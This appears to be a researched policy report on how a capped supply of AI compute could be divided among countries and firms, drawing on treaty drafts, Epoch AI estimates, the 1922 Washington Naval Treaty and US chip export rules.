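# Dividing a Capped Supply of AI Compute Among States and Firms

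## What a compute cap leaves to be divided

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A compute cap would be an international limit on how many of those chips the world may make in a year or hold at one time. No governments have agreed to one. The researchers who propose limits on compute mostly want to slow the development of AI systems they consider dangerous, and they have focused on where to set the limits and how to detect violations.

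A cap on total AI compute also creates a problem of distribution. If the number of chips is limited, someone has to decide how many go to the United States, China and everyone else. Each government then has to divide its quota among its own firms, agencies and universities. States have done versions of this with warships, fish, oil and carbon emissions, but the work has barely started for AI chips.

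### The chips and who can make them

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for AI work. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed for drawing images. AI researchers began using GPUs seriously around 2010 to 2012. Training a model means using huge amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, and the largest developers use thousands of chips to do this. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips, and an owner with more chips can run more copies at once. A country's chip count therefore affects how large a model it can train and how much work it can get out of the models it already has.

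AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is the natural place to apply a limit. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and keep from a buyer. A large cluster of chips also draws enough electricity to be hard to hide, and the chips come from very few suppliers.

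Each stage of AI chip production depends on one or a few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors at their core, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor feed it data, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory in quantity. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together at a scale and yield that no other firm matches.

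China is building its own supply chain, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

A cap is conceivable because there are so few chip factories that inspectors could plausibly watch them all. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and, if tracking failed, halt production altogether. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that might become obstacles sooner.

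Chips are already scarce without a treaty. The Washington think tank CNAS (May 2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. For now, price and export controls determine who gets the chips. A treaty cap would change the supply only if negotiators set it below what factories could otherwise produce, and that amount is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate is constant, roughly three-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold dates from the past twelve months, and a year's delay in the talks would more than double the stock to be divided.

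### Three kinds of limit

People use "compute cap" for three different things, and only two of them leave anything to share out.

A production cap limits the number of chips that factories may make in a year, while a stockpile cap limits the number that exist, or that the parties hold, at one time. Under either cap, the national quotas q₁, q₂, …, qₙ can add up to no more than the cap C, so q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ C. Any increase in one state's quota must therefore come from another state's share or from an unallocated reserve.

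A training-run limit forbids anyone from using more than a set number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. The limit applies to each run separately, so a run in India uses up none of a French laboratory's allowance.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the United States holds 72, China holds 10, and the European Union, India and the rest of the world hold 18 between them. Under a stockpile cap of 100 units, India can add five only if others give up five. If the only limit is on the size of training runs, India can buy as much compute as it can afford and train as many models as it likes, provided each run stays below the limit.

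The production cap and the stockpile cap also treat an existing lead differently. Suppose that chips in the illustrative world last four years, that a quarter of every country's initial stock wears out each year, and that a production cap of 25 units a year just replaces the losses. Suppose also that negotiators split the new chips equally among the five parties, which is about as hard on the leader as any plausible formula. The United States would lose 18 units and gain five each year, leaving it with 59 after one year, 46 after two, and an equal share of 20 only after four. A stockpile cap with equal quotas would require it to scrap or hand over 52 units on the first day.

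A production cap is also easier to enforce than a stockpile cap. It requires inspectors at a handful of factories, while a stockpile cap requires a census of chips already installed around the world. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably identify data centres of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but smaller sites start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. Nobody has measured the stock precisely enough to divide it to the nearest percentage point.

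A training-run limit avoids these difficulties and leaves no quotas to argue over, but it does not affect everyone equally. It restricts the few developers who want to train above it most. On its own, it also leaves the existing distribution of chips unchanged. If two countries obey the same limit and one has seven times as many chips, that country can still run about seven times as many copies of an equally capable model.

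### What the proposals cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the best-known early draft, would limit the size of training runs, despite its title, and not the total supply of compute. It proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to develop, with regulation from 10²¹ upwards. States would report where their large concentrations of chips were, but they could own any number of chips. The draft's only sentence on distribution is a promise to work in good faith so that the potential benefits of safe AI reach the whole world.

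In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

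Unlike Miotti's proposal, the agreement provides for a cap on chip production. Under Article VI, an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, may limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to allow replacement of old chips and modest growth while preventing breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and builds past its limits before others can respond.

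Article VI has no figure for that limit and no rule for sharing it, but it includes a presumption that chip sales between parties will be approved. By default, then, the market allocates chips within the total the Council sets. They go to whoever pays most, which in practice means the firms that are buying most of them today.

Scher and colleagues could reasonably argue that shares matter less under their scheme than under others. If inspectors watch every large cluster and nobody may use one for dangerous training, which state hosts the cluster is of secondary importance. This holds only while every state stays in the agreement. A state that withdraws keeps its chips, and one with 72 units is then in a very different position from one with 10. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips in existence may make breakout dangerously quick, and that destroying the chips and the factories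 would buy far more time.

The forecasters of the AI Futures Project released "Plan A", a scenario rather than a treaty text, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes a joint regime in which the United States and China take control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. Manufacturers may ship only to licensed customers. The binding limit is a ceiling on AI capabilities, which is the same for both countries and which they raise at the same pace.

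The blogger thinks China would accept the deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But two countries can be tied in capability with unequal shares of hardware, and the blog post doesn't specify how they would divide the chips. Other states would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, all in unspecified amounts. The blogger calls including them "a nice gesture", since in the blogger's view no other country can do much with AI anyway.

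Koopmanschap and Barten allow a wider check. They compared eight proposals, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and listed the compute thresholds in each. Four have numbers:

| Proposal | Largest permitted training run | Production cap listed |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | No |
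| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | No |

Four of the eight proposals set compute thresholds, which differ by a factor of a thousand, and several proposals add thresholds for post-training or processing speed. The other four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open. Only two of the eight include a production cap, which would force a division. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no entry for how to divide one, but this is weak evidence that the proposals neglect the question, because the comparison was designed to study enforcement and deliberately left treaty rules aside. The November 2025 draft is better evidence because it is specific on other points. It requires a chip register within 120 days and an update every 90 days, yet it leaves the size of the production cap to later negotiation, and the article that creates the cap does not mention how to divide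 it.

### Where the compute is now

Any negotiation would start from a very uneven distribution of compute. In the newest estimate by country, published on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including the European Union, India, Japan and the Gulf states. The estimate draws on customs records and domestic production data, and it includes the chips that China makes for itself.

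An older estimate is similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large clusters rather than shipments, and found that the United States had about 75% of total performance and China had 15%. China's drop from 15% to 10% may be due more to the change in method than to a real decline.

The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. China's total could therefore be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Customs records don't resolve the uncertainty because they are inconsistent. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

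A chip can also be assigned to a country by its owner or its user instead of its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of chips from five large designers. That is close to the American share by location, but the two measures differ because these companies also run data centres abroad and other owners keep chips in the United States. Counting by user could give another result, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page.

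### The decisions in order

An allocator who starts from these figures has eight decisions to make, and their order matters. The parties must know what they are counting before they can use a formula to set quotas, and a government must have a quota before it can issue permits.

1. Choose between a cap on yearly production and a cap on the total stock, and settle which chips count and in what unit.
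2. Decide whether a chip belongs to the country where it stands, the country of its owner or the country of its user, and pick the date of the baseline, the record of holdings from which the quotas follow.
3. Choose the formula for national quotas, which might reward existing holdings (grandfathering), population, economic size or some mixture.
4. Check the result against what the strongest states could get by refusing to sign, and adjust it if one of them would do better outside.
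5. Set aside a reserved share for states that hold little compute, and decide whether they receive chips of their own or time on a pooled facility that several states govern together.
6. Divide each national quota among firms, government bodies and researchers by means of permits.
7. Decide whether states may trade their quotas and firms their permits, and with whom.
8. Fix the dates on which the quotas come up for revision or lapse, and the test for whether they have locked today's leaders in place.

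## How the Washington Naval Treaty set its ratios and why they broke down

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the closest precedent for a compute cap with national quotas. The British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy were rivals, but they agreed to limit capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the strongest weapons of their day, and divided the total by a fixed ratio. The ratio lasted about 14 years, until Japan gave notice and left.

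All five signatories had been on the winning side in the First World War. With Germany's fleet gone, the three largest navies had begun competing with each other to build warships. The United States was partway through a programme of 16 new capital ships, Japan wanted eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was planning bigger ships. Politicians in all three countries were looking for a way to avoid the expense.

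### Hughes's opening offer

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Delegates expected speeches of welcome, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, presented a detailed plan that named the ships he wanted to scrap. Under the plan, governments would abandon their building programmes and scrap some older ships. Each navy's allowance would follow its existing strength, measured by the tonnage of its capital ships. Hughes also asked for a ten-year "naval holiday" in which nobody would build a new capital ship. The full text of the plan is in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

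| | Unfinished or planned ships to scrap | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| British Empire | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Japan would also cancel eight planned ships that it had not started building. Hughes asked the most of his own country, the United States, which had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships, some of them over 80% complete. He left France and Italy for later, arguing that the war had distorted the size of their navies.

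The final treaty was close to this offer. The United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

### What counted as existing strength

Hughes's rule was a form of grandfathering. He argued that one nation was as free to compete as another, and that each could find grounds for building more. Stopping at the existing balance meant the delegates did not have to agree on how large a navy each country needed. But Hughes counted work already done on unfinished ships as existing strength, which favoured the United States.

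Japan's tonnage relative to the United States depended on whether unfinished ships were counted, according to the figures in Hughes's proposal and in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, the report of New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922). Japan had about 480,000 tons of finished ships to the American 728,000, or 66%. If every ship on Hughes's lists is counted at its full planned size, Japan had only about 55%, because the United States had more than twice as much tonnage under construction. Hughes's figure of 60% lies between the two.

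The dispute was sharpest over one ship, the 33,800-ton battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan listed it for scrapping as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned it, according to *The Naval Ratio*, a press report from that November in the Papers Past archive. The Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had donated money to help pay for it. In a count of finished ships, the *Mutsu* alone accounted for nearly five percentage points of the ratio.

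Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. To restore the balance, the United States finished two of the ships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones. Both countries agreed to retire older ships in exchange. Because of the dispute over one borderline ship, the three navies ended up with five modern battleships that the original plan would have ruled out.

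Salmond's report gives the fleets each power kept and the ceilings the fleets would move towards as new ships replaced old ones, a process due to finish in 1942. The parties also promised not to transfer warships to other navies.

| | Ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Final ceiling (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
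| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Each country's ceiling is a multiple of 35,000 tons, the treaty's limit for a new capital ship. Britain and the United States could each have 15 ships of that size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. Dividing 15:15:9:5:5 by three gives 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

Writers usually quote the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, which probably combines figures from two stages of the negotiation. The Spectator (1921) reported that Hughes's opening ceilings were 500,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. On that scale, the 175,000 tons later set for France and Italy would be 1.75.

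### Why Japan accepted 10:6

Japanese naval doctrine required a fleet at least 70% as large as the American one. The navy's planners expected to fight the US Pacific Fleet first and the Atlantic Fleet afterwards. If the Americans had ten units and split them evenly, seven Japanese units would meet five in the first battle, and the planners thought this margin was enough to win the second battle too. With a ratio of 10:6, Japan would have only six against five.

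The delegation, led by the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, therefore arrived with 10:7 as its minimum. His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought Japan was entitled to full equality and considered even 10:7 a large concession.

The Americans refused to move from a 10:6 ratio, and Japan's navy minister asked Tokyo what to do. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the reply. The navy still considered 10:7 essential, but it thought the collapse of the conference would be worse, because Japan could not keep up with the United States in the faster building race that would follow.

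Japan gave way mainly because of the cost of that race. Its government already spent 48% of its budget on arms. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that President Warren Harding told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Harding was partly bluffing. Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that Congress had already rejected one large building programme and slowed another. But the Japanese government could not count on Congress to keep limiting construction. Katō Tomosaburō also saw that an unequal ratio would restrain Britain and the United States, which could otherwise have built a much larger lead than 10:6.

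In return, Japan also got a freeze on naval bases. Japan, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortify existing ones across much of the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's home islands. Battle fleets need bases for fuel and repairs, so an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. The freeze therefore made a fleet 60% as large as the American one more valuable to Japan. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, concluded that the treaty gave Japan unchallengeable control of East Asian waters, even though its smaller fleet was unlikely to be able to invade the eastern Pacific.

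American codebreakers were secretly reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, and they learned that the delegates had permission to fall back to 10:6. This helps explain why Hughes held out for that ratio, but not why Tokyo was willing to accept it.

The naval treaty was part of a larger settlement. Britain, France, Japan and the United States promised to consult each other in a Pacific crisis, and all nine governments at the conference signed a treaty on China's independence. Britain also agreed to end its alliance with Japan, a condition the Americans had set for the naval treaty.

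### Why France resented parity with Italy

France asked for 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan's allowance, and got 175,000. Its delegates particularly disliked having the same ceiling as Italy. Hughes's existing-strength rule would have favoured France, whose fleet in 1922 was 21% larger than Italy's. To reach the common ceiling, France would eventually have to give up about 46,000 tons and Italy less than 8,000.

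Geography made parity with Italy worse for France, because the Iberian peninsula separates France's Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts, while Italy's coasts are much less divided. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an article republished by Teaching American History, noted that equal fleets therefore gave Italy a potential advantage. If France kept a third of its ships in the Atlantic, it would have only two-thirds of Italy's strength in the Mediterranean.

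France gave way under British and American pressure, but only after the other powers agreed to leave cruisers and submarines out of the ratio. That concession made the agreement possible but left a large gap in its limits.

### How the ratios ended

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Britain had been as unwilling as France to accept a limit on numbers. It had wanted to ban submarines, and when that failed it refused to limit the ships that hunted them. Salmond recorded that Britain had needed at least 3,000 anti-submarine craft during the war to deal with an average of nine or ten German submarines near its coasts.

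Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum permitted size. By 1927, Hoffman calculates, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. That was 138% of the American tonnage, although the treaty allowed Japan only 60% of the American tonnage in battleships.

The United States tried to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers at a conference in Geneva in 1927, with 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain. France and Italy declined to attend. Britain wanted 70 cruisers totalling 560,000 tons to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted a smaller number of large ones. Japan asked for 70% of the American figure. The conference ended after about six weeks without an agreement.

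Negotiators in London succeeded in 1930 by dividing each type of ship separately. The United States got more heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain got more light ones, so each received more of the type it wanted. Japan's share also varied by type:

| | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
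| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | equal | equal | 100% |

The London treaty allowed Japan 66% of the American total across the three types of surface ship, and equality in submarines brought it closer to the 70% it had always wanted. The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936.

These terms were better for Japan than those of 1922, but they split its navy. Officers in the Treaty Faction thought the limits protected Japan from an arms race it would lose. The Fleet Faction, under Katō Kanji, considered them a humiliation, and Katō resigned in protest at the London terms. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had signed them, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. In 1932, young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. A new navy minister then removed leading supporters of the treaties from the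 high command.

In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Its delegates walked out of the next London conference in early 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

France had broken its own limit by then. In 1935 it laid down a battleship that took it past the 70,000 tons of new building allowed before the treaty expired, and in December 1936 it laid down another. When Britain objected, the French replied that Britain had just signed a naval agreement with Germany that overrode the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. Rearmament by Germany, which had no quota under the Washington treaty, made France's quota harder to keep.

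### Whether the treaty succeeded

Critics of the treaty hold it partly responsible for the weakness of the American navy in 1941. Costlow argues that the treaty moved the arms race into cruisers instead of ending it, and that it made Congress reluctant to build even the permitted ships, since a later treaty might require the navy to scrap them. By 1941, Japan's leaders thought they had a short time to attack before American shipbuilding overtook Japan's.

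Hoffman replies that the United States would not have built a larger navy without the treaty. Congress was cutting the naval budget before the conference met, and between 1923 and 1932 it authorised fewer ships than the limits permitted. By 1936, Japan had nearly filled its aircraft carrier allowance, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons short of its own. On this view, the limits mainly restrained Japan.

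Whether Hoffman or Costlow is right depends on what Congress would have done without a treaty. The evidence from before 1922 supports Hoffman, because the treaty cannot have caused cuts that preceded it. Costlow's argument is stronger for the 1930s, when ministers and legislators had reason to expect further limits. But the United States reacted slowly even after Japan gave notice, and its 1936 plans did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed Congress, the president and public opinion rather than the treaty. He was defending his own work, but the dates support his account.

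Maurer and Maurer put more weight on whether Japan believed that the United States would win a building race. Japan's leaders believed this in 1922 and accepted the 10:6 ratio. During the Depression, a new group of naval leaders decided that American industry would matter little if American politicians were unwilling to use it. This account explains the timing of both the agreement and its collapse better than the other accounts. It is less good at explaining the anger of Katō Kanji and his followers, who objected to an inferior ratio from the start.

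Whether the treaty succeeded also depends on the goal. It held the ratio in capital ships for over a decade, and Japan completed no new battleships while the building pause lasted, but it did not stop naval competition or prevent a Pacific war. It also had a large effect that few people intended: according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, the limits encouraged governments to turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Carriers proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War. In 1922 Salmond had already criticised the treaty for limiting battleships while leaving aircraft, the greatest danger to them, free to develop.

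### How far battleships resemble chips

Battleships were few, visible, slow to build and owned by governments. AI chips share some of these features, mostly at the factory rather than in the data centre.

The five powers kept 70 capital ships between them, few enough for the treaty to list each one by name. In their draft AI agreement, Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's list of ships to be scrapped. Nobody could list each of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, or negotiate separately over every doubtful case as the delegates did over the *Mutsu*. The comparison works better for the few factories that make the chips.

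Battleships were also "easy to define and hard to hide", according to the defence website 19FortyFive. The treaty had no inspectors, but countries could find each other's battleships without them. Measuring warships was harder. Japan understated the size of some cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, and two American carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit.

Large data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships, but small ones are easier to hide. Inspectors might also need to check what chips are doing, which could expose their owners' secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that this problem would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already handled, but only if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips that protect those secrets.

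Japan formally withdrew from the naval treaty, but if inspection failed, a country might break a compute treaty in secret. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* contrasts Japan's exit with the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which other countries continued to obey, and argues from this against binding limits on AI. The argument is strong against rules on software or research, which are hard to check, but weaker against a limit on large chip clusters.

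Chips differ most from battleships in how quickly they can change the balance of power. Japan began designing its giant *Yamato*-class battleships in 1934, laid down the first in 1937 and completed it only in December 1941, so its rivals had years to respond.

A new chip factory also takes years to build, but an existing one can produce chips continuously. At the growth rate described earlier, a state that left a treaty might double its holdings in about a year if it had access to working factories, but could do very little without them. In 1922 all three leading powers had their own shipyards. Today the United States relies on a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, so its threat to win a race would depend partly on a foreign company.

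Chips also wear out sooner than battleships. Hughes's plan let navies begin replacing a battleship once it was 17 years old, so a ten-year pause in building would have left most of the fleet in service. If chips last four years, as in the illustrative world of 100 units, a ten-year pause in making them would leave none in service. Negotiators would therefore need to settle from the start how to divide replacements.

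The starting gap is also wider. Hughes's existing-strength rule would give the United States 72 of the 100 units and China 10. China's share would be 14% of the American one, compared with the 60% for Japan that angered the Fleet Faction.

A cap on chips might also shift competition elsewhere, as the cap on battleships did. Better algorithms can get more from the same chips, although *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls computing power the main driver of AI performance, which would make substitutes hard to find. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but they propose limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before it is trained. They expect to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. Chip quotas have a similar weakness, since a country with better algorithms could have less hardware and still be ahead in AI.

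The last difference is that governments owned the battleships, so Hughes could offer to scrap 15 unfinished ones without asking a company to give up its business. Most AI compute belongs to private companies, which use it to serve paying customers. Hughes faced a similar problem with aircraft, and he proposed no limit on naval aircraft because commercial ones were too easy to adapt for military use. AI chips are more like those aircraft than like battleships, because the same chip can train a dangerous system or run an ordinary business service.

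## How US export rules have rationed AI chips by country

The United States has come closer than anyone else to setting national quotas for AI chips, without negotiating them. Most advanced AI chips depend on American designs or manufacturing technology, and US export law can apply to a chip made abroad if American technology went into making it. A Malaysian company buying chips from a factory in Taiwan may therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department.

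These export rules differ from a compute cap because they never limited the total number of chips. A chip that the US government kept from India could go to Texas or Australia instead. But the officials who wrote the rules had to decide which countries to treat alike, how many chips each could have and who could exceed the limit. Negotiators of a treaty capping compute would face the same choices.

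Between October 2022 and the end of 2024, US export controls mostly determined who could buy advanced chips, with China as the main target. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited how many chips buyers could get.

### Three groups of countries

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, put 18 partners in the most favoured group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could import any number of chips for use at home or in another partner country, once they certified that they would not pass them on.

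BIS would normally refuse applications for China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places, nearly all under US arms embargoes. Every other country fell into a middle group and got a numerical cap.

BIS chose the partners based on whether a government could stop chips leaking to rivals and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the partners did not include Poland, the Baltic states, Greece or Portugal, although all of them belong to NATO. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members could buy without limit.

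### The cap for the middle group

Each middle-group country could have 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) installed by the end of 2027. A chip's TPP is how many trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so CSIS calculated that the cap equaled 49,901 H100s. That many would have cost around $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older type.

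The cap was the same for every country in the group, regardless of population. It would have allowed India, with about 1.4 billion people, one H100-equivalent for every 28,000 people, and Switzerland, with nine million, one for every 180.

BIS wanted the number to let middle-group countries develop any AI model short of the most advanced, and did not derive it from population, economic size or existing holdings. It aimed to keep the larger allowances it offered approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the best models. A single supplier can openly set quotas to preserve its lead, but negotiators would struggle to get the countries kept behind to sign an agreement that did the same.

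The cap also stayed fixed while chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s, and described this as a shrinking cap. That is slightly misleading, because by the TPP measure 13,000 GB300s provide as much computing power as 50,000 H100s. The cap would, however, have shrunk relative to the market. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a fixed amount falls to about a sixth of its original share of annual sales in two years.

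### How countries and companies could exceed it

The cap on a country's chips was partly a bargaining tool, since a government could double it by agreeing to give the United States assurances about protecting the chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these agreements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States.

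Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. Each buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, and that many came from universities and hospitals. But ten buyers in one country who each took the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027 would have imported about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the national cap.

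The biggest exception was for companies that met BIS's security standards. A company based in a middle-group country could apply to become a "national validated end user" with its own allowance, which rose every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Who could hold the chips | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a middle-group country, through 2027 | 790 million | 49,901 |
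| The same buyers, if their government gave assurances | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One approved national company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that an approved company's chips did not count towards the national cap. One such company could therefore have held more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary licensed buyers in a country combined, and several such companies could operate in the same country.

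Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partners could get a broader approval from BIS to build data centres around the world. An approved company could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil and 250,000 across the whole middle group, but would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. Unlike the national cap, these limits grew with a company's total computing power.

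The 49,901-chip limit restricted buyers who had not satisfied BIS, and BIS hoped it would push them to seek approval. It had so many exceptions that it did not cap the total number of chips in a country. This approach works for a supplier that does not mind how large the total gets, but it would not work under a treaty cap.

Ordinary buyers would draw on their country's cap in the order they applied, which would give companies a reason to claim chips early and hoard them. BIS therefore required applicants to show a purchase order for the actual quantity, and licences would normally expire after a year. BIS also planned to publish how much of its cap each country had used. CSIS still expected governments to decide which of their companies got the chips.

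### Why nobody enforced the caps

The countries building large data centres had the most to lose. Malaysia's capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS judged that the country would be hit hardest, followed by India. The American cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company past the 7% limit. An Oracle executive attacked the rule in a series of blog posts.

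The rule would not have left every middle-group country worse off. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have given them a known allowance and a way to get more.

CSIS thought the capped countries would resent both the limit on chips and a foreign government forbidding them to catch up in AI, even though many had little chance of leading. It suggested that some might work together to develop their own mid-range chips, or build on freely available Chinese models.

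It also predicted that Donald Trump would probably keep and expand the rule. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, his administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement, but the old rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

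No country ever reached its cap under the Diffusion Rule and had to stop buying, so the rule is useful evidence about how people react to quotas, but not about whether quotas work.

### The H200 limit for China

The next limit applied to China, which the Diffusion Rule had shut out. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip there in return for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. According to JD Supra (2026), BIS would now consider applications for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

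Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume made for the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026). Each Chinese customer reportedly had a ceiling as well. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States before export. The law firm Covington's briefing *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the easier treatment applied only to exports from the United States, so a company still could not expect permission to send the same chips to China from a third country.

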